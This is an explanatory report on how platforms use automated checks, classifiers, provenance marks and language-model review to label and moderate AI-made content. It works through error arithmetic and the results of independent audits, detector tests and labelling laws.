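# How platforms check AI-made user content against their rules, and how far the checks can be trusted

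## How an automated policy check works and how its errors are counted

Social media and video platforms publish rules about what users may post, and they rely on software to enforce most of them. Some of the content this software checks is AI-made, meaning text, images, audio, video or chatbots that a user produced wholly or largely with a generative AI tool. For each item, the platform must choose whether to label it, show it to fewer people, stop it from earning money, remove it or leave it alone. A policy check is an automated decision on whether an item complies with the platform's written rules. Companies publish figures on how often their checks are right, but these are easy to misread, partly because people use "accuracy" for several different measures.

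Automated checks are older than today's AI video tools. Many platforms rushed to adopt them early in the 2020 pandemic, as York and McSherry recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026). Machines now make most moderation decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing large language models trained on its rules. Since 2024, YouTube has labelled videos whose creators disclose AI use, and in May 2026 it began detecting AI use automatically as well, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026).

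### From upload to appeal

Suppose a user generates a photorealistic AI clip of hospital workers turning wounded patients away and uploads it. Platforms keep much of their procedure private, but Meta, YouTube and the smaller network Bluesky together disclose enough to show how such a clip would be checked.

Software can first compare the file with a bank of files that the company has already judged. YouTube blocks exact copies of videos that it has found in violation, and Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how Meta also acts on near copies. A newly generated clip has no match in the bank, so this step matters only once other people repost it. If a file is banked by mistake, the software repeats the mistake on every matching post. A human reviewer at Meta once wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank, and the software then removed the cartoon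 wherever it appeared. The Oversight Board found that 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

Provenance data comes next. This is information, attached to or embedded in a file, that records how someone made the file. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* gives four grounds for an AI label, which tells viewers that an item was made or altered with AI. The grounds are the creator's disclosure, the use of YouTube's generators, metadata in the C2PA format (a technical standard for provenance) and detection by internal systems.

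Classifiers then score the content itself. A classifier is a model trained to sort items into fixed categories, usually by producing a score that software compares with a threshold. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this step in detail in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. Bluesky sends images, and single frames of videos, to a commercial service called Hive, which returns scores between 0 and 1 for about a hundred visual concepts. A separate program turns some of those scores into labels by fixed rules. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label. Meta divides the work similarly, with one model to predict whether an item breaks the rules and another system to decide whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a person. These checks help little with the hospital clip, because a score for blood or nudity doesn't indicate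 whether the scene ever happened.

Language-model review is better suited to such a clip, at least in principle. A large language model receives the item together with the written rule and returns a verdict, often with reasons. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey by Google researchers, covers the use of these models at every stage of moderation. Cost limits their use, so platforms route easy cases to small models and keep large ones for ambiguous content, according to Help Net Security's summary of the survey, *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*. Even a large model may be unable to tell from the clip and the rule alone whether a real hospital turned anyone away.

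The platform then either acts or does nothing. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) notes that the EU's Digital Services Act counts demotion, demonetisation, removal and account termination as moderation. The Oversight Board warns that violations recorded by automated systems can add up quickly enough to get an account disabled.

If the clip stays up, a viewer may report it, but a person may not review the report. Meta, for example, lets its technology settle some reports alone. Human review is slower. On Bluesky, the median pornography label arrived 5.5 seconds after the post, while the median "rude" label, which staff apply by hand according to Bluesky's transparency report, arrived after 8.4 days. Choosing which posts people should review is also difficult. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study using public comment data, cautions that a model can be confident about content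 on which people disagree. A platform that escalates only low-confidence items may therefore fail to send reviewers the satire and reclaimed slurs they should see.

The uploader can usually appeal, but the appeal may also be decided automatically. During the Israel-Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital and then rejected the user's appeal. Both decisions were based on a classifier score, with no human involved. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) commits to having people make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, but not whenever a user appeals the removal of a post.

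### Made with AI, or against the rules?

A platform can check whether someone made the hospital clip with AI and whether the clip breaks a rule. Provenance data and AI detectors can help show whether AI was used. Whether the clip breaks a rule depends on what it shows, whom it might harm and what the rule allows.

On YouTube, an AI label alone does not change how the platform recommends a video or whether the video can earn money, and the Community Guidelines apply to every video regardless of how it was made. Under TikTok's rules, AI-made content can still be considered harmful and forbidden even if it is labeled, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation*.

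Someone looped a moment from footage of President Biden placing a sticker on his granddaughter, without using AI, so that he appeared to touch her inappropriately. The Oversight Board concluded that the risk of misleading viewers mattered more than the editing method. In a later decision, the Oversight Board (2026) held that an AI-made video needed a "High Risk AI" label but did not meet the threshold for removal. A perfect AI detector would have flagged only the second video, and the platform would still have had to decide what to do about each.

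The use of AI is sometimes evidence about whether content follows the rules. The Board wants platforms to treat AI generation of an intimate image as a sign that the person shown did not consent. It does not think a label fixes the problem, because the harm comes from people sharing and seeing the image. YouTube can also penalise creators who persistently fail to disclose realistic AI use. But its disclosure rule exempts unrealistic scenes and minor edits, so knowing that a video was made with AI is not enough to tell whether its creator broke the rule.

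### The arithmetic of a million posts

Scoring a check requires ground truth, which is the set of verdicts treated as correct, usually those of trained human reviewers. We assume for now that these verdicts are perfect. In this example, a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, and 1% of them break a rule (the prevalence). The check flags 90% of the rule-breaking posts (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted posts (its false-positive rate).

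| | Breaks the rule | Permitted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule. Here it is 9,000 out of 28,800, or about 31%. Accuracy is the share of all posts that the check sorts correctly. It is about 98%, because nearly all posts are permitted and the check passes most of them, but a check that flagged nothing would reach 99%.

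Precision depends heavily on prevalence. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the same check, precision rises to 83% if 10% of posts break the rule and falls to about 4% if 0.1% do. A company that tests its check on a collection with many violations will therefore measure a higher precision than the check achieves on ordinary traffic. Prevalence can also refer to views instead of posts. Google's *Transparency Report* estimates the share of YouTube views that go to violating videos, excluding spam, so a violating video that nobody watches does not raise the estimate.

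The same mistakes can look large or tiny depending on the denominator. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at the end of the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced in the third quarter of 2025. That could still mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. Both figures cover all content, not just AI-made items. To reach 91% precision in the million-post example without losing recall, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 2% to about 0.09%.

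Companies seldom publish recall, the share of all violations that a check catches. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) states that, for most types of violation, its technology finds more than 90% of the content Meta acts on before anyone reports it. This figure covers only the content Meta caught, so it could be the same even if Meta had missed half of all violations.

### Moving the threshold

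A classifier's error rates are partly a matter of choice, because the platform sets the score at which it acts. Raise the threshold and the check wrongly flags fewer permitted posts, but misses more violations. Lower it and the reverse happens. Invented but plausible figures for the same million posts give the scale:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Violations missed | Permitted posts flagged | Precision |
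|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 97% | 6% | 300 | 59,400 | 14% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 990 | 86% |

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its confidence thresholds for removing content from Israel and Gaza, and its systems removed a great deal that broke no rule. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced the opposite change, saying Meta would require "much higher confidence" from its filters before taking content down (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). A better classifier can improve both recall and precision, but a rise in precision alone may mean only that the company now acts on fewer doubtful cases.

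Some harmful posts on Bluesky go unlabelled because they score just below the threshold. Singh and colleagues matched each of 336 labelled posts with the most similar unlabelled post. Of the unlabelled posts, 36 were harmful but had been missed by both Bluesky and the researchers' copy of its rule program. In 22 of these, a relevant score was at least 0.55 but below the threshold. The other 14 scored high only on concepts that the rules ignore, so changing the threshold would not have caught them.

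### When reviewers disagree

Real ground truth is less reliable than the million-post example assumes. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of the items the company acted on, and that they sometimes make mistakes. Two people may judge the same item, with a third to break ties. A tiebreaker produces a verdict even when the rule has no clear answer. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, compares such cases to constitutional law, where 26 of the 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided over two decades drew dissents. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) adds that when a rule allows more than one defensible decision, a score based on agreement with one human label mixes the model's errors with the moderator's leanings and the vagueness of the rule.

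When violations are rare, small changes in labelling can change the results a lot. Suppose reviewers recognise all 10,000 violations in the million posts but also mistake 1% of the permitted posts for violations. The 9,900 false violations nearly double the measured prevalence. Similarly, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures.

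Models are also starting to supply the ground truth. Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes such a method. Using models makes frequent measurement affordable, but it also raises the chance that a check and the test of that check are wrong about the same posts.

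### Whose number is it?

A company-reported figure is a performance number from the platform itself, based on data and methods that outsiders cannot inspect. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written by Meta employees, explains that the people who estimate quality share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are measuring, and that "correct" means correct by the platform's own standard. If the check, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a rule in the same way, measured precision goes up while successful appeals go down. Appeals can reveal some errors, but never the total number.

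An outside test is a measurement by people independent of the platform, with a described method. The Bluesky audit is one, and it covers all content, whether or not it was made with AI. To estimate precision, the researchers judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. Labelled posts don't include the violations that a check missed, so to estimate recall the researchers also read 1,000 posts drawn at random. They judged 27 of these harmful, and Bluesky had labelled six of the 27, which gives a recall of 22%.

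Outside tests also have weaknesses. The 95% margin on that recall runs from roughly 11% to 41% because the sample had only 27 harmful posts. The judges were co-authors and saw replies without the conversation around them, and the two main judges agreed on 91% of posts. The precision figure also gives nine labels equal weight, although Bluesky applies the pornography label far more often than the rest and the researchers found no errors in it. The study prints its counts, so readers can weight each label by its actual volume, which raises precision to about 95%. The lower figure reflects how the service does across kinds of harm, while the higher one reflects how often a typical label is right.

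Some evidence falls between the two types. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) assesses how YouTube estimates views of videos that break its rules. Barnett is an academic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Google commissioned and paid for the work.

Whether a check deserves trust therefore depends on which decision it makes, how often it is wrong, who measured that error rate, and what remedy a wrongly treated user has. A 2% false-positive rate puts a mistaken AI label on 19,800 of the million posts. On YouTube, most creators could correct that label themselves by changing one answer in a form, but not if it came from C2PA metadata or a manual review. A check that closes accounts would, at the same rate, shut out up to 19,800 people who had broken no rule, and the first thing to find out would be whether a person reads their appeals.

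## Whether platforms label AI-made images and videos

An AI label on the hospital clip would warn viewers that nobody filmed the scene. In October 2025, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, posted hundreds of AI-made images and videos on five platforms, and about two-thirds of them got no label. Labelling should be one of the easier policy checks, because many generators mark their output and the platform's software only has to find the mark. A second audit in March 2026 helped show where the labelling was failing.

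### From generator to label

A generator can mark a file in three ways. It can attach Content Credentials, a record in the C2PA format of where the file came from and how it changed. It can fill in the Digital Source Type, a field in the photo metadata standard from the IPTC, a news industry standards body. Or it can embed an invisible watermark in the picture itself, as Google does with SynthID. Google has put SynthID in more than 100 billion images and videos, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*, and in May 2026 OpenAI agreed to add SynthID to its images.

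When someone uploads an image or video, the platform's software looks for a mark it can read. If it finds one, the platform can show an AI label. Each of these steps can fail.

AI generators sometimes leave no mark, or leave one that a platform doesn't check for. Indicator found in March 2026 that Meta didn't seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai, even though Meta is on the steering committee of the coalition behind C2PA. Meta AI fills in the IPTC field instead, according to IPTC's account of the audit, so only platforms that check that field can recognise its images.

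The mark can also disappear before the platform looks for it. Metadata is separate from the picture, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and software that resizes or compresses the file may discard it. In Indicator's audit, the device used for the upload affected whether a label appeared. A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the picture, but the platform needs software that can detect it. YouTube can read both SynthID and C2PA data.

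Other platforms check for only some of the marks. LinkedIn reads C2PA data but not the IPTC field, while Instagram seems to do the opposite, according to IPTC. Pinterest checks both, but it can't interpret the more complex C2PA records that Google writes, so it recognises OpenAI's images and misses Google's.

Finally, a platform may read the mark but show users no label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform may also put the label where few people will look. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), by Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, found that in June 2025 Instagram's website showed no AI labels and its app often hid them behind an extra tap. YouTube kept most of its labels in the expanded video description until May 2026, when it moved the labels for realistic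 content to just below the player or, for Shorts, onto the video.

### What uploaders and visual detectors add

Many AI-made files reach platforms without a readable mark. To label them, a platform has to rely on uploaders to disclose that they used AI, or on visual detectors, classifiers that look for traces of AI generation in the picture.

Platforms differ in what they ask of uploaders. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) covers the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms, collected in spring 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI-made content, most often by extending existing content rules to it or by providing for disclosure. The rest relied on their general rules. Platforms' written policies can differ a lot from what they do. LinkedIn had no clear requirement to disclose AI use, according to Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report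 2* (2026), but it tied for the best result in Indicator's March audit.

Even when platforms require users to disclose AI-made content, viewers may not see a label. Meta has required labels for realistic video and audio but not for still images. TikTok accepts a hashtag or a line in the description as disclosure, and viewers may have to expand the description to see it.

Many uploaders don't comply with labelling rules. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos. Only 10% of the creators labelled their AI content consistently, and 29.6% never labelled it. These accounts exist to attract views, so the figures may not hold for people who post AI videos occasionally.

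Instagram has begun to penalise users who don't label AI-made content. During 2026 it told accounts built around an AI-generated person to label their profiles or lose recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. On 2 December it extended the penalty to unlabelled realistic AI images and videos, according to Hutchinson's (2026) *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*. To enforce these rules, Instagram has to detect AI content that users haven't labelled.

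YouTube automatically labels a video only if the creator hasn't said whether they used AI and its system detects significant photorealistic AI use. Most creators can change that label, unless the video came from YouTube's own generators or has C2PA metadata marking it as fully AI-generated. 9to5Google found little detail on whether YouTube reviews these changes. If it doesn't, a creator can deceive viewers by removing the label.

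### Indicator's two audits

Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta carried out Indicator's first audit over three weeks and published it in October 2025. They shared 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, but labelled only 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

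For the second audit, in March 2026, Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. The table combines Indicator's totals with IPTC's account of which generators each platform recognised.

| Platform | Share labelled | OpenAI items | Google items | Meta AI items |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All | All | None |
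| Pinterest | 67% | All | None | Labelled |
| YouTube | About 50% | All | Probably about half | None |
| TikTok | About a third | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Apparently none | Apparently none | Some |

The entry for YouTube's Google items is an inference that assumes each generator supplied a third of the items. That assumption would also explain why LinkedIn and Pinterest tied at 67%, since each missed one generator entirely. If it holds, Meta AI made 35 of Instagram's 105 images, and Instagram labelled at most 15 of those 35, fewer than half of the images from its own parent company's generator.

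Instagram labeled 15 of 105 items, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 22%. Chance alone can't explain why it did so much worse than LinkedIn. But the interval assumes a random sample, whereas Mantzarlis chose the generators, and a platform's score depends heavily on that choice. If half of the items had come from Meta AI, LinkedIn would have scored 50% instead of 67% with the same software.

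This also makes it hard to measure change by comparing the two audits. Indicator reports that every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in March than in October. But the October posts included output from TikTok's own tool, while the March items came only from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Google had also started to attach C2PA metadata more consistently, which could raise a platform's score even if the platform changed nothing. TikTok's improvement is harder to attribute to these differences, because it labelled no AI videos from outside tools in October but about a third of the March set, which came entirely from outside tools.

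Both audits measured recall, the share of AI-made items that got a label, on a fairly easy task, because the test files came from large companies, most of which mark their output. Many files on a real platform come from tools that add no mark, or are copies that have lost it. But some real uploaders disclose their AI use, so their uploads get labels even when the automatic check fails. YouTube's score may also be out of date, since the March audit came before YouTube introduced visual detection.

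### Three billion labels, out of how many?

TikTok had labelled over 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by late 2025, according to the Daily Mirror's *TikTok announces updates designed to increase transparency around AIGC*. By July 2026 the total was over 3 billion, according to C2PA (2026), which counts "pieces of content", and ChannelX (2026), which counts videos. TikTok reported these figures itself, and they combine creators' own labels with those based on Content Credentials and TikTok's invisible watermark. TikTok tells viewers whether a label came from detection, the creator or one of its own tools, according to its *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content*, but its total doesn't separate these sources.

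TikTok's total of 3 billion labels doesn't show how many AI-made items it misses. If TikTok labels 75% of them, there are 4 billion in all and 1 billion have no label. If it labels 10%, there are 30 billion and 27 billion have no label. The total would also keep growing if people uploaded more AI videos while TikTok labelled a shrinking share of them. It may also include some real videos that TikTok labelled by mistake.

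Meta's totals have the same limitation. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) covers 29 days in October 2024, when users saw "AI info" labels on over 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and over 330 million on Instagram. The figures do show that Instagram users rarely interacted with the labels. Instagram displayed them more than a trillion times, and users clicked on them or took some other action about 60 million times, or roughly once per 17,000 displays.

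To estimate the share of AI-made posts that a platform fails to label, researchers have to identify the AI-made posts in a sample themselves and then check those for labels. Stanusch and colleagues at the research group AI Forensics did this in June 2025 with the top 30 search results for hashtags such as #health, #history and #trump in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people judged each item without seeing its label or hashtags, and after an initial round they disagreed on about 4% of items. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and only around half of those had a label.

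On Instagram, the researchers found only 13 AI-made posts, three of which (23%) had a label. With so few posts, the 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 50%, so the study can't establish that Instagram labelled a smaller share than TikTok.

The group's later, much larger study of mass-producing accounts covered 43,798 TikTok posts from August and September 2025, and 55% had neither a label nor a disclosure in the description. TikTok's own generic label appeared on only 1.38%, so nearly all the disclosure came from creators. In 293 posts, hidden metadata showed that TikTok's system had wrongly classed the content as not AI-generated. The researchers concluded that TikTok's total of 1.3 billion probably understated the amount of AI content on the platform. That seems right, but nobody can use the 55% to calculate the true total, because the researchers chose accounts that post almost nothing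 but AI videos.

Labels are rarer still on AI-made misinformation. Science Feedback and its partners sampled posts on six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025, and professional fact-checkers identified those that were false or misleading. Of the misleading posts with AI-made images or video, 16.5% had a visible label. One unlabelled YouTube video, with 61,700 views, featured "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated doctor with fake diplomas who claimed that honey raises testosterone.

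Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* gives labelling figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These are probably each platform's contribution to the overall rate of 16.5%, since they add up to almost exactly that. The full report describes them as the share of each platform's AI-made misinformation that had a label, which can't be right, because an overall rate can't be higher than the highest platform's rate.

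In all these studies, people had to recognise AI content by eye, so the samples leave out the most convincing fakes, the ones viewers most need labelled.

### When real photographs get an AI label

Platforms also make the opposite mistake, labelling real photos in a way that suggests AI made them. In September 2024 Meta changed its "AI info" label to penalise photographers less for using an AI feature in Lightroom or Photoshop to adjust a real photo, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). These photographers had used AI, but viewers could easily take the label to mean that the whole picture was fake. Meta moved the label into the post's menu when AI had only edited the content. However, an AI edit can change what a real photograph appears to show, and viewers are now less likely to notice the label on those photographs too.

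Platforms can also label videos that were made with AI but don't need a label under the platform's own rules. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) collected over 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags. TikTok often failed to label videos that its guidelines covered. YouTube Shorts labelled videos more often, but many of the videos it labelled didn't meet YouTube's criteria.

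It is unclear how often platforms label real content as AI. Science Feedback found in 2026 that there was no detailed public documentation of how accurate their detection systems are. The nearest evidence comes from tests of commercial detectors. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They took 15 authentic photos related to the US-Iran war and used AI to make two altered versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy edit changed the photo's meaning, for example by adding a missile strike. The table shows how many of the 15 images in each group the detectors classed as AI-generated.

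| Detector | Real photos | Light edits | Heavy edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |

(For Hive's heavy edits, NewsGuard gives both "nine" and 73.33%, which would be 11.)

Across all five detectors, the false-positive rate on real photos was 13%. The two detectors with no false positives, Hive and Sightengine, also missed more heavy edits than the other three. Raising a detector's threshold for flagging an image produces the same trade-off, although these detectors may differ in other ways. Flagging a lightly edited photo as AI is correct if the label means that someone used AI, but misleading if viewers take it to mean that the scene is false.

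With only 15 photos per group, even a detector that correctly identified every real photo could have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 20%. The photos were also a hard test. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that images from conflict zones often have blur and high contrast, which can mislead detectors. Blachez and colleagues used each company's free or cheapest version and counted any score of 50% or more as a judgment that the image was AI-made. A platform would need a much higher threshold, since a 13% false-positive rate would label about one in eight real images as AI-made.

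The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reported better results for real content. In its tests, detectors recognised real images more reliably than fake ones and performed well on real videos. But most missed AI alterations to real photos, and most judged an altered image of a woman's arrest in Minneapolis, posted by the White House, to be real. The two tests used different images, so they don't contradict each other, but neither gives an error rate that would apply to the detectors YouTube or Instagram use. There is less evidence on AI-made video than on images.

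When a detector wrongly flags a real video as AI-made, people can use the result to support false claims. After Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to refute claims that he had been killed, social media users ran it through the detector Hive, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Some then cited the result as proof that he was dead. NewsGuard confirmed that the video was authentic and suggested that a filter or light edit had misled the detector.

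Under Instagram's new enforcement, unlike on YouTube, a photographer could lose reach if the system mistakes a real picture for undisclosed AI. Hutchinson reports that Instagram acknowledges its systems may get this wrong and lets creators request a review.

### What the law requires of generators and platforms

Labelling laws came into force in several places during 2025 and 2026, but they place most of the duties on the companies that make generators.

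In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to companies that make AI systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers). Providers must make AI-generated content detectable, and according to Indicator, all providers that offer their products in the EU have until 2 December 2026 to do so. The 82 companies that signed the relevant part of a voluntary code of practice have also agreed to offer a public detector.

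Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not apply to platforms that merely distribute AI content, as Stanusch and colleagues point out. Google and Meta have duties under it because they make generators, but it doesn't require YouTube or Instagram to label what users upload from elsewhere. People often describe the law too broadly. EBU (2026), for instance, states that all AI-generated or modified content in the EU has needed a label since August, and The Next Web described the Act as requiring platforms to label such content.

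In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. The measures listed in Article 35 include marking realistic fakes prominently and giving users an easy way to mark such content themselves. The article gives regulators grounds to ask why a platform labels so little, but it sets no minimum share that a platform must label.

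California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer a public tool that checks whether content came from their systems. From 1 January 2027, an amendment passed in 2025 will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data and show users what it records. That would address two of the failures in Indicator's audits, platforms not reading marks and not showing the ones they read, but it won't help with files that have no mark.

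When Gao and colleagues wrote their study, China was the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on every kind of AI-generated content, including content people distribute in public online spaces. Indicator lists India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places that have approved labelling rules or are about to bring them into effect.

AI companies have been slow to comply. After the August deadline, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with many users, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven didn't appear to have one. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

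## What happens when a model is given the written rules

Even if the hospital clip is labeled as AI-made, the platform still has to decide whether it breaks a rule. Classifiers learn to make such decisions from posts that reviewers have already judged, while in language-model review the platform gives the model the written policy. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested how well language models apply such policies, mostly on text and still images.

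### One prompt, one verdict

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that researchers at Meta AI tested. Software joins an instruction, the policy and the content into a single prompt. The content can include the account's name, biography, follower count and recent posts as well as the item under review. The instruction tells the model to go through the policy step by step and end with a verdict in a fixed format that other software can process.

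A language model generates text in small units called tokens, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Where the verdict belongs, the software can therefore record how probable "violation" was, as well as which verdict came out. The platform flags the item if

P(violation | instruction, policy, content) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that engineers choose by trying the check on items with known verdicts. From here on, language-model review works like a classifier, with the same trade-off between wrongful flags and missed violations.

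Changing a rule takes less work with language-model review than with a classifier. If a platform decides to allow slurs that people use about themselves, updating a classifier requires reviewers to relabel old posts and engineers to retrain the model. With language-model review, someone edits a sentence in the prompt. The model may still not apply the new rule, because its earlier training also affects what it treats as offensive.

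### Training a model to follow rules

Platforms can use a general-purpose model as it comes or train it further for moderation. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers give the model prompts together with the correct answers and adjust it to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring program rewards the good ones. Liu and colleagues had the model answer each prompt several times and compared the answers with one another. An answer with reward *Rᵢ* received the score

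*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

and training made answers with positive scores more likely. If two of eight answers reach the right verdict, those two gain and the other six lose. If all eight are right, none of them beats the average and the model learns nothing from that post.

This method needs few labels, which matters because good labels are scarce. Meta's expert reviewers take a couple of months to train and then produce a few hundred labels a week. On three tasks drawn from Meta's production data, models trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands. On one task, the 61 examples on which a model's own answers disagreed worked as well as the full set of 677, with F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.87. (F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only if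 both are.)

The company reported these figures itself, and the paper calls the tasks only Task1, Task2 and Task3, so outsiders can't tell which rules the models had to apply. Scores also varied a lot between experiments. In another test on the same task, the same base model reached an F1 of only 0.61, with 71% recall and 54% precision.

A model fine-tuned on one company's rules may keep applying them when its prompt contains different ones. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to avoid this. Its training data pairs the same post with one policy that forbids it and another that allows it. For example, one hate speech policy might ban microaggressions against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like will get one of the two cases wrong, so the model has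 to use the policy text to get both right. The finished model has 9 billion parameters, runs on a single consumer-grade graphics card and returns only a 0 or a 1.

On its makers' own hate speech test, CoPE had 89% precision and 93% recall, compared with 97% and 78% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On harassment, CoPE had 69% precision and 78% recall, while GPT-4o flagged no permitted posts but caught only 17% of the violations. On Ethos, a hate speech dataset from other researchers, both models had an F1 score of 0.84.

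Ethos is probably the fairer comparison, because a moderation tool based on GPT-4 produced most of the labels for the in-house tests. People mainly reviewed posts whose labels changed when the policy was reworded, so a mistake the tool made under both wordings could end up in the ground truth. Chakrabarti and Willner also founded Zentropi, which sells this kind of moderation. GPT-4o dates from 2024.

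CoPE's training also left out every policy that requires judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended. That makes sense for a model that receives only a rule and a text, but checking the hospital clip requires those judgments.

### Written rules or past decisions

A platform can also guide a model by example, giving it earlier posts and the verdicts on them. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares the choice between rules and examples to the choice between legal systems based on codes and those based on precedent. The researchers tested both approaches on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts in four groups of 1,000. Two of the groups, random posts and posts that Bluesky had labelled, appear to be the ones Singh and colleagues used in their audit. Majumdar and colleagues added a group of unlabelled posts that closely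 resembled the labelled ones and a group of posts from verified organisations. They judged every post themselves, and found 34.6% of the first added group harmful and none of the second.

When the prompt contained only Bluesky's short definitions of its labels, models flagged far more random posts than the human judges did. Detailed rules about what each label covers and exempts roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, which supplies Bluesky's classifiers. The best example-based prompts contained ten typical posts for each label and ten safe posts.

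These are the results for the random posts, which come closest to ordinary traffic:

| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5, written rules | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, examples | 53% | 67% | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, written rules | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, examples | 31% | 92% | 0.47 |
| Llama 4, written rules | 30% | 83% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6, examples | 27% | 88% | 0.42 |
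| GPT-5.6, written rules | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4, written rules | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

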